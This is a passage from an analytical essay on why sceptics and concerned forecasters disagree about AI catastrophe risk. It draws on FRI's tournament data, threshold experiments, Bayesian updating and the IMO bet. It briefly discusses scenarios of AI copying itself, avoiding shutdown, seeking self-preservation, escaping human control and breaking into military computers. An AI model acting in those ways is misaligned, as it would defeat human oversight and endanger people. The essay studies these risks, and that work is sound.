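The second hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. To test it, the participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers they expected to change their estimates the most. Some of these would widen the gap between the groups and others would narrow it. The one expected to narrow it most was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The expected effect was small. In one typical pair, the sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%.

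| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would therefore push these two further apart, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic would hardly react. Rosenberg and colleagues gave a yes a 22% chance, a compromise between the two forecasts, and calculated that the answer would close about 5% of the gap on average (4.6% using the rounded figures in the table). The gap shrinks only because they used that compromise. If a yes is as likely as the concerned participant thinks, the gap doesn't shrink on average, because it would be inconsistent to expect new evidence to lower your own estimate on average.

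The evidence was much stronger for the third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the longer term. Both groups thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years, but they differed on when they expected this to happen.

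| Period | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly.) The median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

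The fourth explanation was that the groups had different general outlooks on the world. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that predictions based on theory usually fail. The concerned participants noted that the arrival of humans had wiped out many large animals, and they were more willing to trust arguments with several steps. The sceptics also thought that extinction would require a long and unlikely chain of failures, while the concerned participants thought that preventing it would require a long and unlikely chain of successes.

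### How well curves explain the forecasters' answers

Some of these results are what you'd expect if the groups had different curves in mind. People who agree about how capable AI will be in 2030, but disagree about how harm rises with capability, would still disagree once 2030 arrived. That would explain why the best question closed so little of the gap. But any deep disagreement, such as one about morality or whom to trust, would have the same effect, so the 5% figure is only weak evidence that the groups have different curves in mind.

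A good question about curves could in principle have resolved the whole disagreement. Suppose two people agree that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if a steep wall lies ahead and 0.1% if it doesn't, but one thinks the wall is 90% likely and the other 10%. Their overall estimates are about 27% and 3%, and they would agree completely if they learned whether the wall was there. FRI didn't ask a question like this because it needed questions that events could settle, nearly all of them by 2030.

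The closest question was whether the computing power needed to match the best AI performance in a major field would fall a hundredfold within a single month. Such a drop would be a leap in the measured trend, and almost everyone agreed that it would be a bad sign. The question ranked second by the absolute amount of disagreement that learning the answer would remove, but for the typical pair that was only 1.4% of the gap. For a question about a "warning shot", the figure was 1.6%. If the groups disagreed mainly about sudden jumps in the next few years, these figures should have been higher.

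The question about economic growth fits the thesis less well. The concerned group thought there was a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics put the chance at 2%. That is a large disagreement about the steepness of a curve, but settling it would have *widened* the typical gap in risk estimates by about 5%. Ten participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe and eight thought it would mean a lower one. Within the concerned group, six expected lower risk and five expected higher. One reason is that an economy can only grow if people have survived to run it, so rapid growth would suggest both that AI was powerful and that somebody had it under control.

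The participants also disagreed about whether warnings help. FRI asked them how likely a catastrophe would be if AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned participants rated this among the most alarming possibilities on the list, but after an hour their median answer was 17%, lower than their original estimates. One of them said 90% and another 6%. Someone who pictures a slope may see two disasters as a chance to stop, while someone who pictures a wall may see them as proof that the wall is close. That is a plausible explanation for the range, but nobody asked the participants which curve they had in mind, and the change between ten minutes and an hour suggests that many of these answers were not very stable.

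The clearest link between continuity and risk came in a survey at the end, when FRI asked for the sceptics' best arguments. One concerned participant wrote that if AI progress is smooth by default, people may avoid existential catastrophe by default. In that case, an AI would have many rivals almost as capable as itself, and they would have good reason to stop it from breaking into military computers, for example. The participant understood how a belief about curves could affect the risk, but this isn't evidence that such a belief produced anybody's estimate.

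Other results have little to do with curves. The sceptics thought that very few of the goals an AI might develop would require killing everyone, and that deception and violence are inefficient ways to achieve most things. The median concerned participant would have learned a good deal from hearing that prominent alignment researchers had become less worried, but the median sceptic would have learned nothing.

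Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed can't represent everyone who disagrees about AI. They also weren't very good at predicting what would change their minds. The concerned participants had mostly expected new policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet policy news accounted for half of the reductions. Still, the study shows that thoroughly understanding the other side's arguments is not enough to remove the disagreement. The slow-change assumption is the study's best evidence for the thesis, but it was one of several differences, and the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

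### Experiments with a hidden threshold

Experiments on cooperation provide better causal evidence, but they are about a different effect. In these experiments, players must together contribute enough money to avoid a disaster that would hurt them all. The researchers vary how much the players know about the amount needed and observe what the players do.

Suppose ten players have £20 each, and each will lose £18 unless the group contributes £100 in total. If the other nine have paid £10 each, the tenth can pay £10 and keep £10, or pay nothing and be left with £2. So once the players expect each other to pay £10, nobody has a reason to cheat.

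Now suppose the amount needed could be anything from £50 to £150, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra pound reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 18p to the player who pays the pound and £1.80 to the group. The group would do best to contribute £150, but each player does better by keeping the next pound, so contributions collapse and the disaster happens.

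The incentive changes again if the uncertainty is small enough. If the amount needed lies between £95 and £105, an extra pound reduces the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth £1.80 to the player who pays it. With these stakes, players who trust each other to pay should keep paying if the range is narrower than £18 and stop if it is wider.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction by varying the amount of uncertainty. Groups tended to avoid the threshold when the uncertainty was small and to cross it when the uncertainty was large, as their theory predicted. In their earlier experiments, cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain rather than known. Players in these games proposed a target for the group, then pledged an amount, then contributed. When they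 knew the threshold, the three amounts were closely related. When they didn't, they pledged less than their proposals required and contributed less than they had pledged.

The researchers didn't tell the players in the original experiment that it was about the climate, but the comparison is easy to make. If the dangerous concentration of carbon dioxide lies somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million, governments could all recognise that 350 is the safest limit, and the concentration could still end up above 550. The Paris Agreement has two targets, keeping warming well below 2°C and ideally to 1.5°C. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell attribute the two targets to deep uncertainty about where dangerous warming begins.

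These results show that uncertainty about where a wall is can change what people do, but not that it makes them disagree about the probability of disaster. As *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out, the earlier threshold experiments gave players a known probability distribution, so everyone in a group had the same information about the threshold. The players failed because each left it to the others to contribute.

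Uncertainty can distort beliefs as well. In older experiments, people who were unsure of the size of a shared resource tended to overestimate it and take too much. But cooperation can collapse without any such bias, so we can't safely infer a government's beliefs from its behaviour. A government that does little about a threshold may think the danger is small, or it may fully agree with its critics about the danger but expect nobody else to contribute.

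### Timelines, theory and recipes for ruin

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who writes for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, thinks the disagreement about AI risk is "secretly still mostly about timelines". Ten years ago people argued about whether AGI was decades or centuries away. Many sceptics now expect it within ten years, but Cotra suspects they think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world.

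Cotra asks readers to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and materials. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields will make in each calendar year. On the fastest view, AI first improves itself for some months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days. On what people call the slow view, the world becomes unrecognisable within a few years. Cotra thinks most sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly, or perhaps just not to slow down.

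How much AI speeds up progress affects almost everything else. If AI delivers a century of ordinary progress every year, a country with a six-month lead is 50 years ahead in weapons technology. If AI makes progress only 50% faster, the same lead equals nine months of ordinary progress.

Cotra's explanation is largely that people disagree about how steep the curve of physical technology over time is. She notes that AI's mental abilities might rise rapidly but smoothly over the same years, so two people could agree about that curve and disagree about the one for physical technology. FRI's results fit her account quite well. Both groups expected powerful AI this century, but their dates for AI displacing humans were 405 years apart, and the sceptics' reasons included slow adoption, the difficulty of robotics and a long tail of tasks that would still need people. The split over economic growth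 shows the limits of her account, because people who agree on the speed of change can still disagree about how dangerous it is.

A second rival explanation is that some people distrust abstract arguments. In *ASI existential risk*, a talk about artificial superintelligence (ASI), Nielsen (2025) argues that people differ in how much evidence they need and how comfortable they are with simple theoretical models. He compares this with early climate science, when the leading scientists Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether human emissions could warm the planet because they trusted different toy models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus formed only in the 1980s and 1990s.

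Distrust of theory has much the same effect as believing in a gentle curve, though it is not itself a belief about curves and someone who has it may not picture one at all. A person who accepts only observed data can't be persuaded of a wall that nobody has reached, so their estimate will follow the existing trend. This is a serious problem for the thesis, because distrust of theory could lead to both the gradual picture and the low estimate. If it does, changing the person's picture of the curve might not change their estimate.

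Ignorance of the theory doesn't look like the main cause of the disagreement, since FRI's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their views. Field did find that 63% of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. That could be because they hadn't read the arguments, but they might also not have read them because they were never worried.

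Nielsen thinks the underlying question is whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a weapon that could kill nearly everyone and is cheap and easy to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the idea that one exists the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Nielsen admits that nobody knows of one, but he offers some candidates. Scientists once accidentally engineered a version of mousepox that could kill even vaccinated mice. "Mirror" bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, might get past the immune defences of many species, so some researchers have publicly given up work on them. The American bomb designer Ted Taylor believed there was a very simple way to build a nuclear weapon, which would leave getting the nuclear material as the main obstacle.

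If such a recipe exists, the curve has a steep wall. With people's knowledge of biology and physics on the horizontal axis, harm might stay low for centuries and then rise enormously after one discovery. A general belief in continuity isn't enough to settle whether mirror bacteria would survive in the wild, but biologists might be able to find out. In this case, then, people who disagree about the curve are disagreeing about particular facts.

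Nielsen thinks the power to cause harm would be dangerous in anyone's hands, and that too many people dismiss the whole risk because they find it implausible that AI would escape human control. But judging by FRI's figures, the two groups disagreed more about control. For extinction by 2100 through people deliberately misusing AI, the medians were 0.5% in the concerned group and 0.03% among the sceptics, a 17-fold difference. For extinction that an AI causes intentionally, they were 12% and 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. An AI would need some means of killing everyone, so recipes for ruin matter in both cases, but they can't explain why the second gap is wider.

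### Small forces and calm records

Grace has a different complaint, that people arguing for AI risk treat any nonzero force as if it were arbitrarily strong. They notice a pressure in a dangerous direction, such as the commercial reward for building AIs that pursue goals, and conclude that AIs will end up at the dangerous extreme, without considering how strong the pressure is or what opposes it.

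Suppose that with each new generation of AI, developers correct a fifth of its accumulated drift from what they want, and it then drifts one more unit. The total drift approaches five units, so it would never reach a wall at ten. If the AI instead drifted three units per generation, the total would head towards 15 and cross the wall in the fifth generation. Showing only that drift exists therefore doesn't establish whether it will reach the wall.

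In some processes, such as a chain reaction with k at 1.01, a very small force is enough to keep growth going until something outside the process stops it. The same might be true of AIs that improve their successors. Grace's charge is therefore fair against anyone who assumes a runaway process without showing that each round produces more than the last, but less fair against people who give reasons to expect one. FRI's sceptics similarly complained that theory had shown only that dangerous power-seeking was possible, not that it was likely.

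The opposite mistake is to treat a record without catastrophes as proof that no wall exists. Nielsen expects AI to bring great benefits in the near future and people to solve many of its early problems as they arise. He predicts that those who worry about extinction are "mostly going to keep seeming wrong" in the short term, whether or not they are right in the end.

A record without catastrophes should reassure people somewhat. Suppose there are equal chances of no wall and of one wall, which could be at any of the next 20 generations of AI.

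| Safe generations so far | Chance that a wall lies ahead | Chance of hitting it in the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 33% | 3.3% |
| 15 | 20% | 4.0% |
| 19 | 4.8% | 4.8% |

After 19 safe generations, the chance that a wall lies ahead has fallen by a factor of ten, but the risk from the next generation has almost doubled, because the wall, if it exists, must be at the twentieth. The safe record would make anyone who had been sure of a wall look foolish, and someone who judged the next generation by that record alone would worry less as the risk rose. This result assumes that any wall lies within those 20 generations. Without that limit, the risk from the next generation could fall as the safe record grew.

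Experts can make this mistake too. Admiral William Leahy, who advised President Truman, told him that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives. His experience came entirely from explosives that don't depend on a nuclear chain reaction.

Forecasts of AI's abilities have recently erred in the same direction. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Both groups expected progress to be too slow, the experts by five years and the superforecasters, who supplied most of the sceptics for the later project, by ten. This is a reason to give less weight to the assumption that AI changes slowly, though a medal in mathematics is not evidence about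 how much harm the same abilities would do.

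## How to test a belief about a payoff curve

A wrong forecast counts against a payoff curve only if the forecaster derived it from that curve. Two people who disagree can therefore work out in advance what they would expect to observe before any catastrophe if each of their curves were right.

Suppose a company wants to pack the batteries in its warehouse twice as densely. An engineer thinks fires would get steadily larger as the density rose. An insurer thinks they would stay small up to some density, above which one burning battery would set the whole building on fire. Both put the chance of losing the building at 50% if the company goes ahead.

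They first have to agree on both axes. The horizontal axis could be batteries per cubic metre, and the vertical axis the share of the building that the worst fire of the year destroys. If the engineer were plotting the number of fires instead, both of them could be right.

Each then draws a curve that shows their uncertainty. Because the insurer doesn't know where the wall is, the insurer should draw several possible walls instead of their average. As with the pooled lakes, the average would be a gradual slope, much like the engineer's curve.

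Next they look for observations that would differ between the two curves while the building is still standing. A fire that destroys more than 5% of the building by the time the company is halfway to its target density is likely on the engineer's slope and unlikely on the insurer's wall. Measuring how fire spreads between batteries may be even more useful. If each burning battery ignites k others on average, and k is below 1, a fire that starts with one battery burns 1/(1 − k) batteries on average. That is 2 batteries when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. These losses are all trivial in a warehouse of 100,000 batteries, but the insurer could use them to tell how close the wall was.

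Finally, each of them writes down a probability for every observation, along with its exact wording, a deadline and the name of a judge. They need questions they answer differently. Such questions are hard to find, since even the best one in FRI's adversarial collaboration closed only about 5% of a typical gap.

### Updating on a calm record

Suppose the company has got halfway to its target density without a serious fire. The engineer began with a 10% chance of a wall ahead, a 40% chance of a slope leading to the same harm, and a 50% chance of no harm. To update, the engineer multiplies each of these by the chance of seeing no serious fire so far if that possibility were true, then divides each product by the sum of all three, 0.675.

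| | Before | Chance of a calm record | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wall ahead | 10% | 0.95 | 0.095 | 14% |
| A slope to the same harm | 40% | 0.2 | 0.08 | 12% |
| No harm | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 74% |

The total risk falls from 50% to 26%, but the wall becomes more likely. A calm record is strong evidence against the slope but almost no evidence against the wall, so the wall now accounts for over half of the remaining risk, up from a fifth. The company is safer than it seemed, but if a disaster does happen, there will probably be no small fires beforehand.

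The insurer began with the same estimate of the total risk but the opposite emphasis, 40% for a wall and 10% for a slope. After the same calm record, the insurer's estimates are 42% for a wall, 2% for a slope and 56% for no harm. Both reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the insurer now puts the total risk at 44% and the other puts it at 26%.

More calm periods would lower the engineer's total risk only slowly. If a second period were as informative as the first, that risk would fall to 18%, about 85% of it from the wall. The engineer's chance of a wall would drop below the original 10% only after 12 calm periods in a row.

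The engineer's answer depends heavily on the 0.2 figure. If a slope would have produced a calm record 80% of the time, the total risk would fall only to 45%. People should therefore settle these figures before they look at the record, because afterwards it is easy to claim that a slope would surely have caused damage by now.

### Small reversible steps

The company could also add a few batteries at a time and remove them if anything looked wrong. As with a beam loaded in steps, this gives a warning only if each step is smaller than the width of the wall.

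This is harder when damage takes time to appear. If the company raises the density by one percentage point a month and problems take six months to show, it will take six more steps before it sees the first sign, so the wall has to be more than seven points wide. With steps of size h every t months and a delay of d months, the width must exceed h(1 + d/t). Waiting six months between steps would reduce the required width to two points.

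Going back may also be impossible. In some ecosystems, the stable state disappears at the threshold and the system moves to a different one. In *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) explain that restoring the original state then usually means reversing the pressure well past the point where the change happened. For example, a lake that turns murky when pollution reaches 100 units might not clear until pollution falls below 60. The system has no stable state partway through such a change, so even very small steps can't produce a lasting reading from inside the wall.

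Many systems can't be tested in small steps. Nobody can flood a reactor a little deeper each year to see when it fails, so Europe's nuclear stress tests had to rely on assessments of safety margins.

### Safe trials and near misses

People who can't take small steps can at least count safe trials. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n safe trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 300 safe trials in a row we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and after 3,000 that it is below 0.1%.

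That bound covers only the conditions in which the trials took place. Suppose the warehouse has had 10,000 safe days, all cooler than 35°C, and 1% of future days will be hotter than that. The bound for a cool day is 0.03%. The record doesn't rule out a fire on every hot day, so the bound for a randomly chosen future day is about 1.03%. Another 10,000 cool days would reduce this only to about 1.01%.

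We learn more from a near miss than from an uneventful day, especially if the miss was very near. Say the load on a structure exceeds 50% of its capacity on one day in 100, and 60% on one day in 1,000. If the frequency keeps falling tenfold with each further tenth of capacity, the load will exceed full capacity on one day in 10 million. But a Pareto distribution fits the same two observations equally well, and it gives one day in 630,000. If the same two frequencies had been observed at 80% and 90% of capacity, the estimates would have been one day in 10,000 and one day in 7,800. Estimates based on closer misses depend less on the assumed shape of the tail.

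All this requires knowing where the wall is. At Onagawa, people could see that the tsunami had come within about a metre of ground level. AI has no known equivalent of ground level, so nobody can say whether the incidents of 2026 were near misses or ordinary faults far from disaster.

### Early-warning signals

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold, even while they look healthy. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. A ball nudged in a steep bowl returns quickly to the bottom, but it takes longer as the bowl flattens. If a small disturbance shrinks in proportion to e^(−rt), where r is the recovery rate and t is time, the typical recovery time is 1/r, which grows without limit as r approaches zero.

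Random disturbances constantly nudge the system, so an observer doesn't have to. In the simplest model, if the recovery rate r falls from 1 to 0.1 per day, the recovery time rises from one day to ten. The correlation between each day's reading and the next rises from 0.37 to 0.90, and the variance of the readings increases tenfold. Researchers look for these changes in records of plankton, fish stocks and climate.

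This alarm can be made more or less sensitive, and *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports results for two settings. With a threshold of one standard deviation, warnings came up to 16 days before the tipping point, but the false-positive rate was over 50%. With a threshold of two standard deviations, the false-positive rate fell to about 10%, but the alarm detected at most 65% of the real cases.

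Because collapses are rare, most alarms will be false at these rates. If 50 populations out of 1,000 are heading for collapse, the alarm will sound for about 32 of them and for 95 of the 950 healthy ones, so only about a quarter of the alarms are real. When the alarm doesn't sound, the estimated chance of collapse falls from 5% to 2%. An alarm that never sounded would be right 95% of the time, which is why *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024) warns that common scores can give a false impression of a detector's reliability when the event is rare.

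Sampling more often or for longer improves the trade-off between false alarms and missed collapses, and *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) presents a way to calculate the improvement. Where to set the alarm also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Early warning signals* (2013) points out that many false alarms may be acceptable if a missed collapse would do more harm. If a quarter of the alarms are real, a precaution that reliably prevents the collapse is worth taking when it costs less than a quarter of the loss.

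Early warning signals have performed worse outside the laboratory. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined long records of plankton from nine lakes. They tested the signals on 44 series that led up to an abrupt change of the relevant kind and 242 that didn't. Most of the signals did no better than chance, even though the researchers prepared the data in the way that gave the most correct predictions for the changing lakes. Methods that combined several species did slightly better, and a recent machine-learning model did poorly.

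O'Brien and colleagues think one reason is that many abrupt changes in lakes don't involve the kind of threshold that produces slowing down. They classified 18 cases, one for plant plankton and one for animal plankton in each lake, and found evidence of such a threshold in only four. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes list several ways a system can collapse without slowing down first. A random shock may make it collapse while it is still stable, or conditions may change faster than it can follow. Some systems recover faster as they approach the threshold.

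The signals can also appear when there is no wall. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show them but never have an abrupt transition. If an alarm sounds 65% of the time before a wall and 10% of the time in a stable system, hearing it multiplies the odds of a wall against no change by 6.5. But if it also sounds 65% of the time before a gradual decline, it gives people who disagree about a curve no evidence about whether the decline will be gradual or sudden.

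*Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* cites cases where early-warning signals have worked, including ancient climate records, laboratory plankton and an experiment on the food web of an entire lake. The signals are most useful when people understand the mechanism well enough to expect slowing down and can measure often and accurately. The warehouse's insurer is in roughly that position, because k measures how close a chain reaction is.

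### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky made a public forecast of the kind this procedure requires, with explicit probabilities. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would soon win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems in two 4.5-hour sessions. Christiano was extremely doubtful at first, but raised his estimate after looking through past exams.

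Christiano published the final version in February 2022 as *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether an "AI made before the IMO is able to get a gold" in any year from 2022 to 2025, within the contest's time limits. Christiano put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky had earlier given a ">16% probability of the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would "solve the single hardest problem" in one of those years. This was usually the sixth problem, but the bet included a rule for choosing the third in some years.

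The two wordings of the gold forecast differed in meaning. The Olympiad takes place in July, so "by end of 2025" allowed several extra months, and "technical capability" might have included success on old papers. Christiano dealt with this in 2025 by posting detailed rules on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet. The system had to exist before 15 July and finish each day's problems in 4.5 hours, with no partial credit. He said he would have put the probability at about 10% if developers had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 paper, and much higher if they could use any past paper.

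In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, working in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or the internet (*OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*). Two days later Google DeepMind announced that its system had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42 (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The Olympiad's coordinators graded DeepMind's solutions but did not check the system. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that the market resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

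His forecast about the hardest problem did better. No AI solved the sixth problem in 2025, an unusually difficult one in combinatorics. Google DeepMind's systems had solved four problems the year before, but needed two to three days of computation.

Yudkowsky's forecast deserves a little credit. He had given an AI gold medal twice the probability Christiano had, so someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, if this bet is all they consider. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved to only 1.1 to one in Christiano's favour (92% divided by 84%). The factor of two is probably too large, because both men had spent only a short time on the question, and Christiano agreed with a commenter that it would be reasonable not to update much on a single bet of this kind.

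The bet is even weaker evidence about whether AI progress is continuous. Christiano explained in advance that there was almost no trend to extrapolate and that few people had been investing in automated theorem proving, so his belief that progress is smooth in crowded fields didn't imply a clear prediction. Yet he also said a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on gradual scaling. Combined with his 8% probability of a gold medal, those figures imply that he thought one was about 13% likely if takeoff would be hard and 6% likely if it wouldn't. So he did expect the result to be some evidence about takeoff, though only about as strong as the evidence it gave about the two forecasters.

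The details of the 2025 contest weaken the evidence further. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything it had managed. On this view, the medal mainly showed better reliability, and an exam with two moderately hard problems would have been more informative. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, by contrast, calls the result a big deal because prediction markets had given it low odds and general-purpose language models achieved it. Both points are reasonable, but they concern how fast and how broadly AI is improving, not whether it improves in jumps. Christiano said in 2025 that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, which is a good reason to expect faster progress than he did.

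A question about the path would have tested continuity better. In the original discussion, Christiano suggested that an AI that won gold would have only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would give a higher probability to a leap straight past human level. The AIs solved five. This fits Christiano's view slightly better, but the number of problems solved never became part of the formal bet.

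### The wager on mice

Shah and Wentworth came close to a better test of continuity when they discussed whether scientists' ability to extend the lives of mice would jump. Shah could imagine staking $100 against Wentworth's $300 that it wouldn't. At those odds, Wentworth would break even if the chance of a jump were 75%. He thought the chance was about 75%, so he wasn't keen, and they didn't pursue the bet.

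Their discussion did reveal how confident Wentworth was, which his arguments alone hadn't. But Shah's offer depended on having a good way to measure the outcome and evidence that people were putting a lot of effort into the problem, and they had neither. To make the offer workable, they would have to specify whether "lifespan" means that of the oldest mouse or the average of a treated group, how large an increase counts as a jump, and how much research spending counts as a lot of effort. They would also need a deadline, since without one Wentworth could always say the jump was still to come.

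### Choosing when nobody can run the test

Some predictions can't be settled in time to be useful. Yudkowsky suggested that, under Christiano's views, the world economy was more likely to double within four years at some point before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on such growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, and would collect his winnings only just before it did. Likewise, no safe experiment can show how much people would lose beyond a wall that nobody has crossed.

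It may still be possible to choose well without knowing the curve. One way is to compare the options under each possible curve and see whether the disagreement affects the choice. The warehouse company might have three options, with these gains and losses in millions of pounds:

| | No harm | Slope | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack the batteries densely | +10 | −20 | −100 |
| Pack them densely, with firebreaks | +7 | +2 | −8 |
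| Change nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the calm record, the engineer expects dense packing to lose £9 million on average without firebreaks and gain £4.3 million with them. The insurer expects it to lose £37 million without firebreaks and gain £0.6 million with them. They still disagree about the risk, but both would build the firebreaks. Both would also have chosen firebreaks before the calm record, so the record didn't change the decision.

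The break-even points mark the limits of this agreement. If the only danger is a wall, firebreaks are the best option when the wall's probability is between about 3% and 47%. If the only danger is a slope, they are best when its probability is above 12%. People whose estimates fall within these ranges can agree to build firebreaks without settling their disagreement about the curve.

This works only if some option limits the loss under either curve. The company can test its firebreaks by setting fire to one small section, but there may be no similar small test for a disaster that would affect everyone at once. Without firebreaks, the company has to choose between packing densely and changing nothing. If a wall is the only danger, packing densely is worthwhile only when the probability of a wall is below 9%, so people whose estimates fall on opposite sides of that figure will disagree about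 what to do.

They can still agree in advance on when to stop. The engineer would stop after a fire that destroyed 5% of the building, and the insurer would stop when k reached 0.8, even if nothing serious had burned. The company can adopt both rules and stop when either is met. If the engineer is right that fires will grow without a chain reaction, k should stay well below 0.8, and the insurer's rule will cost the company only what it spends on measuring k.
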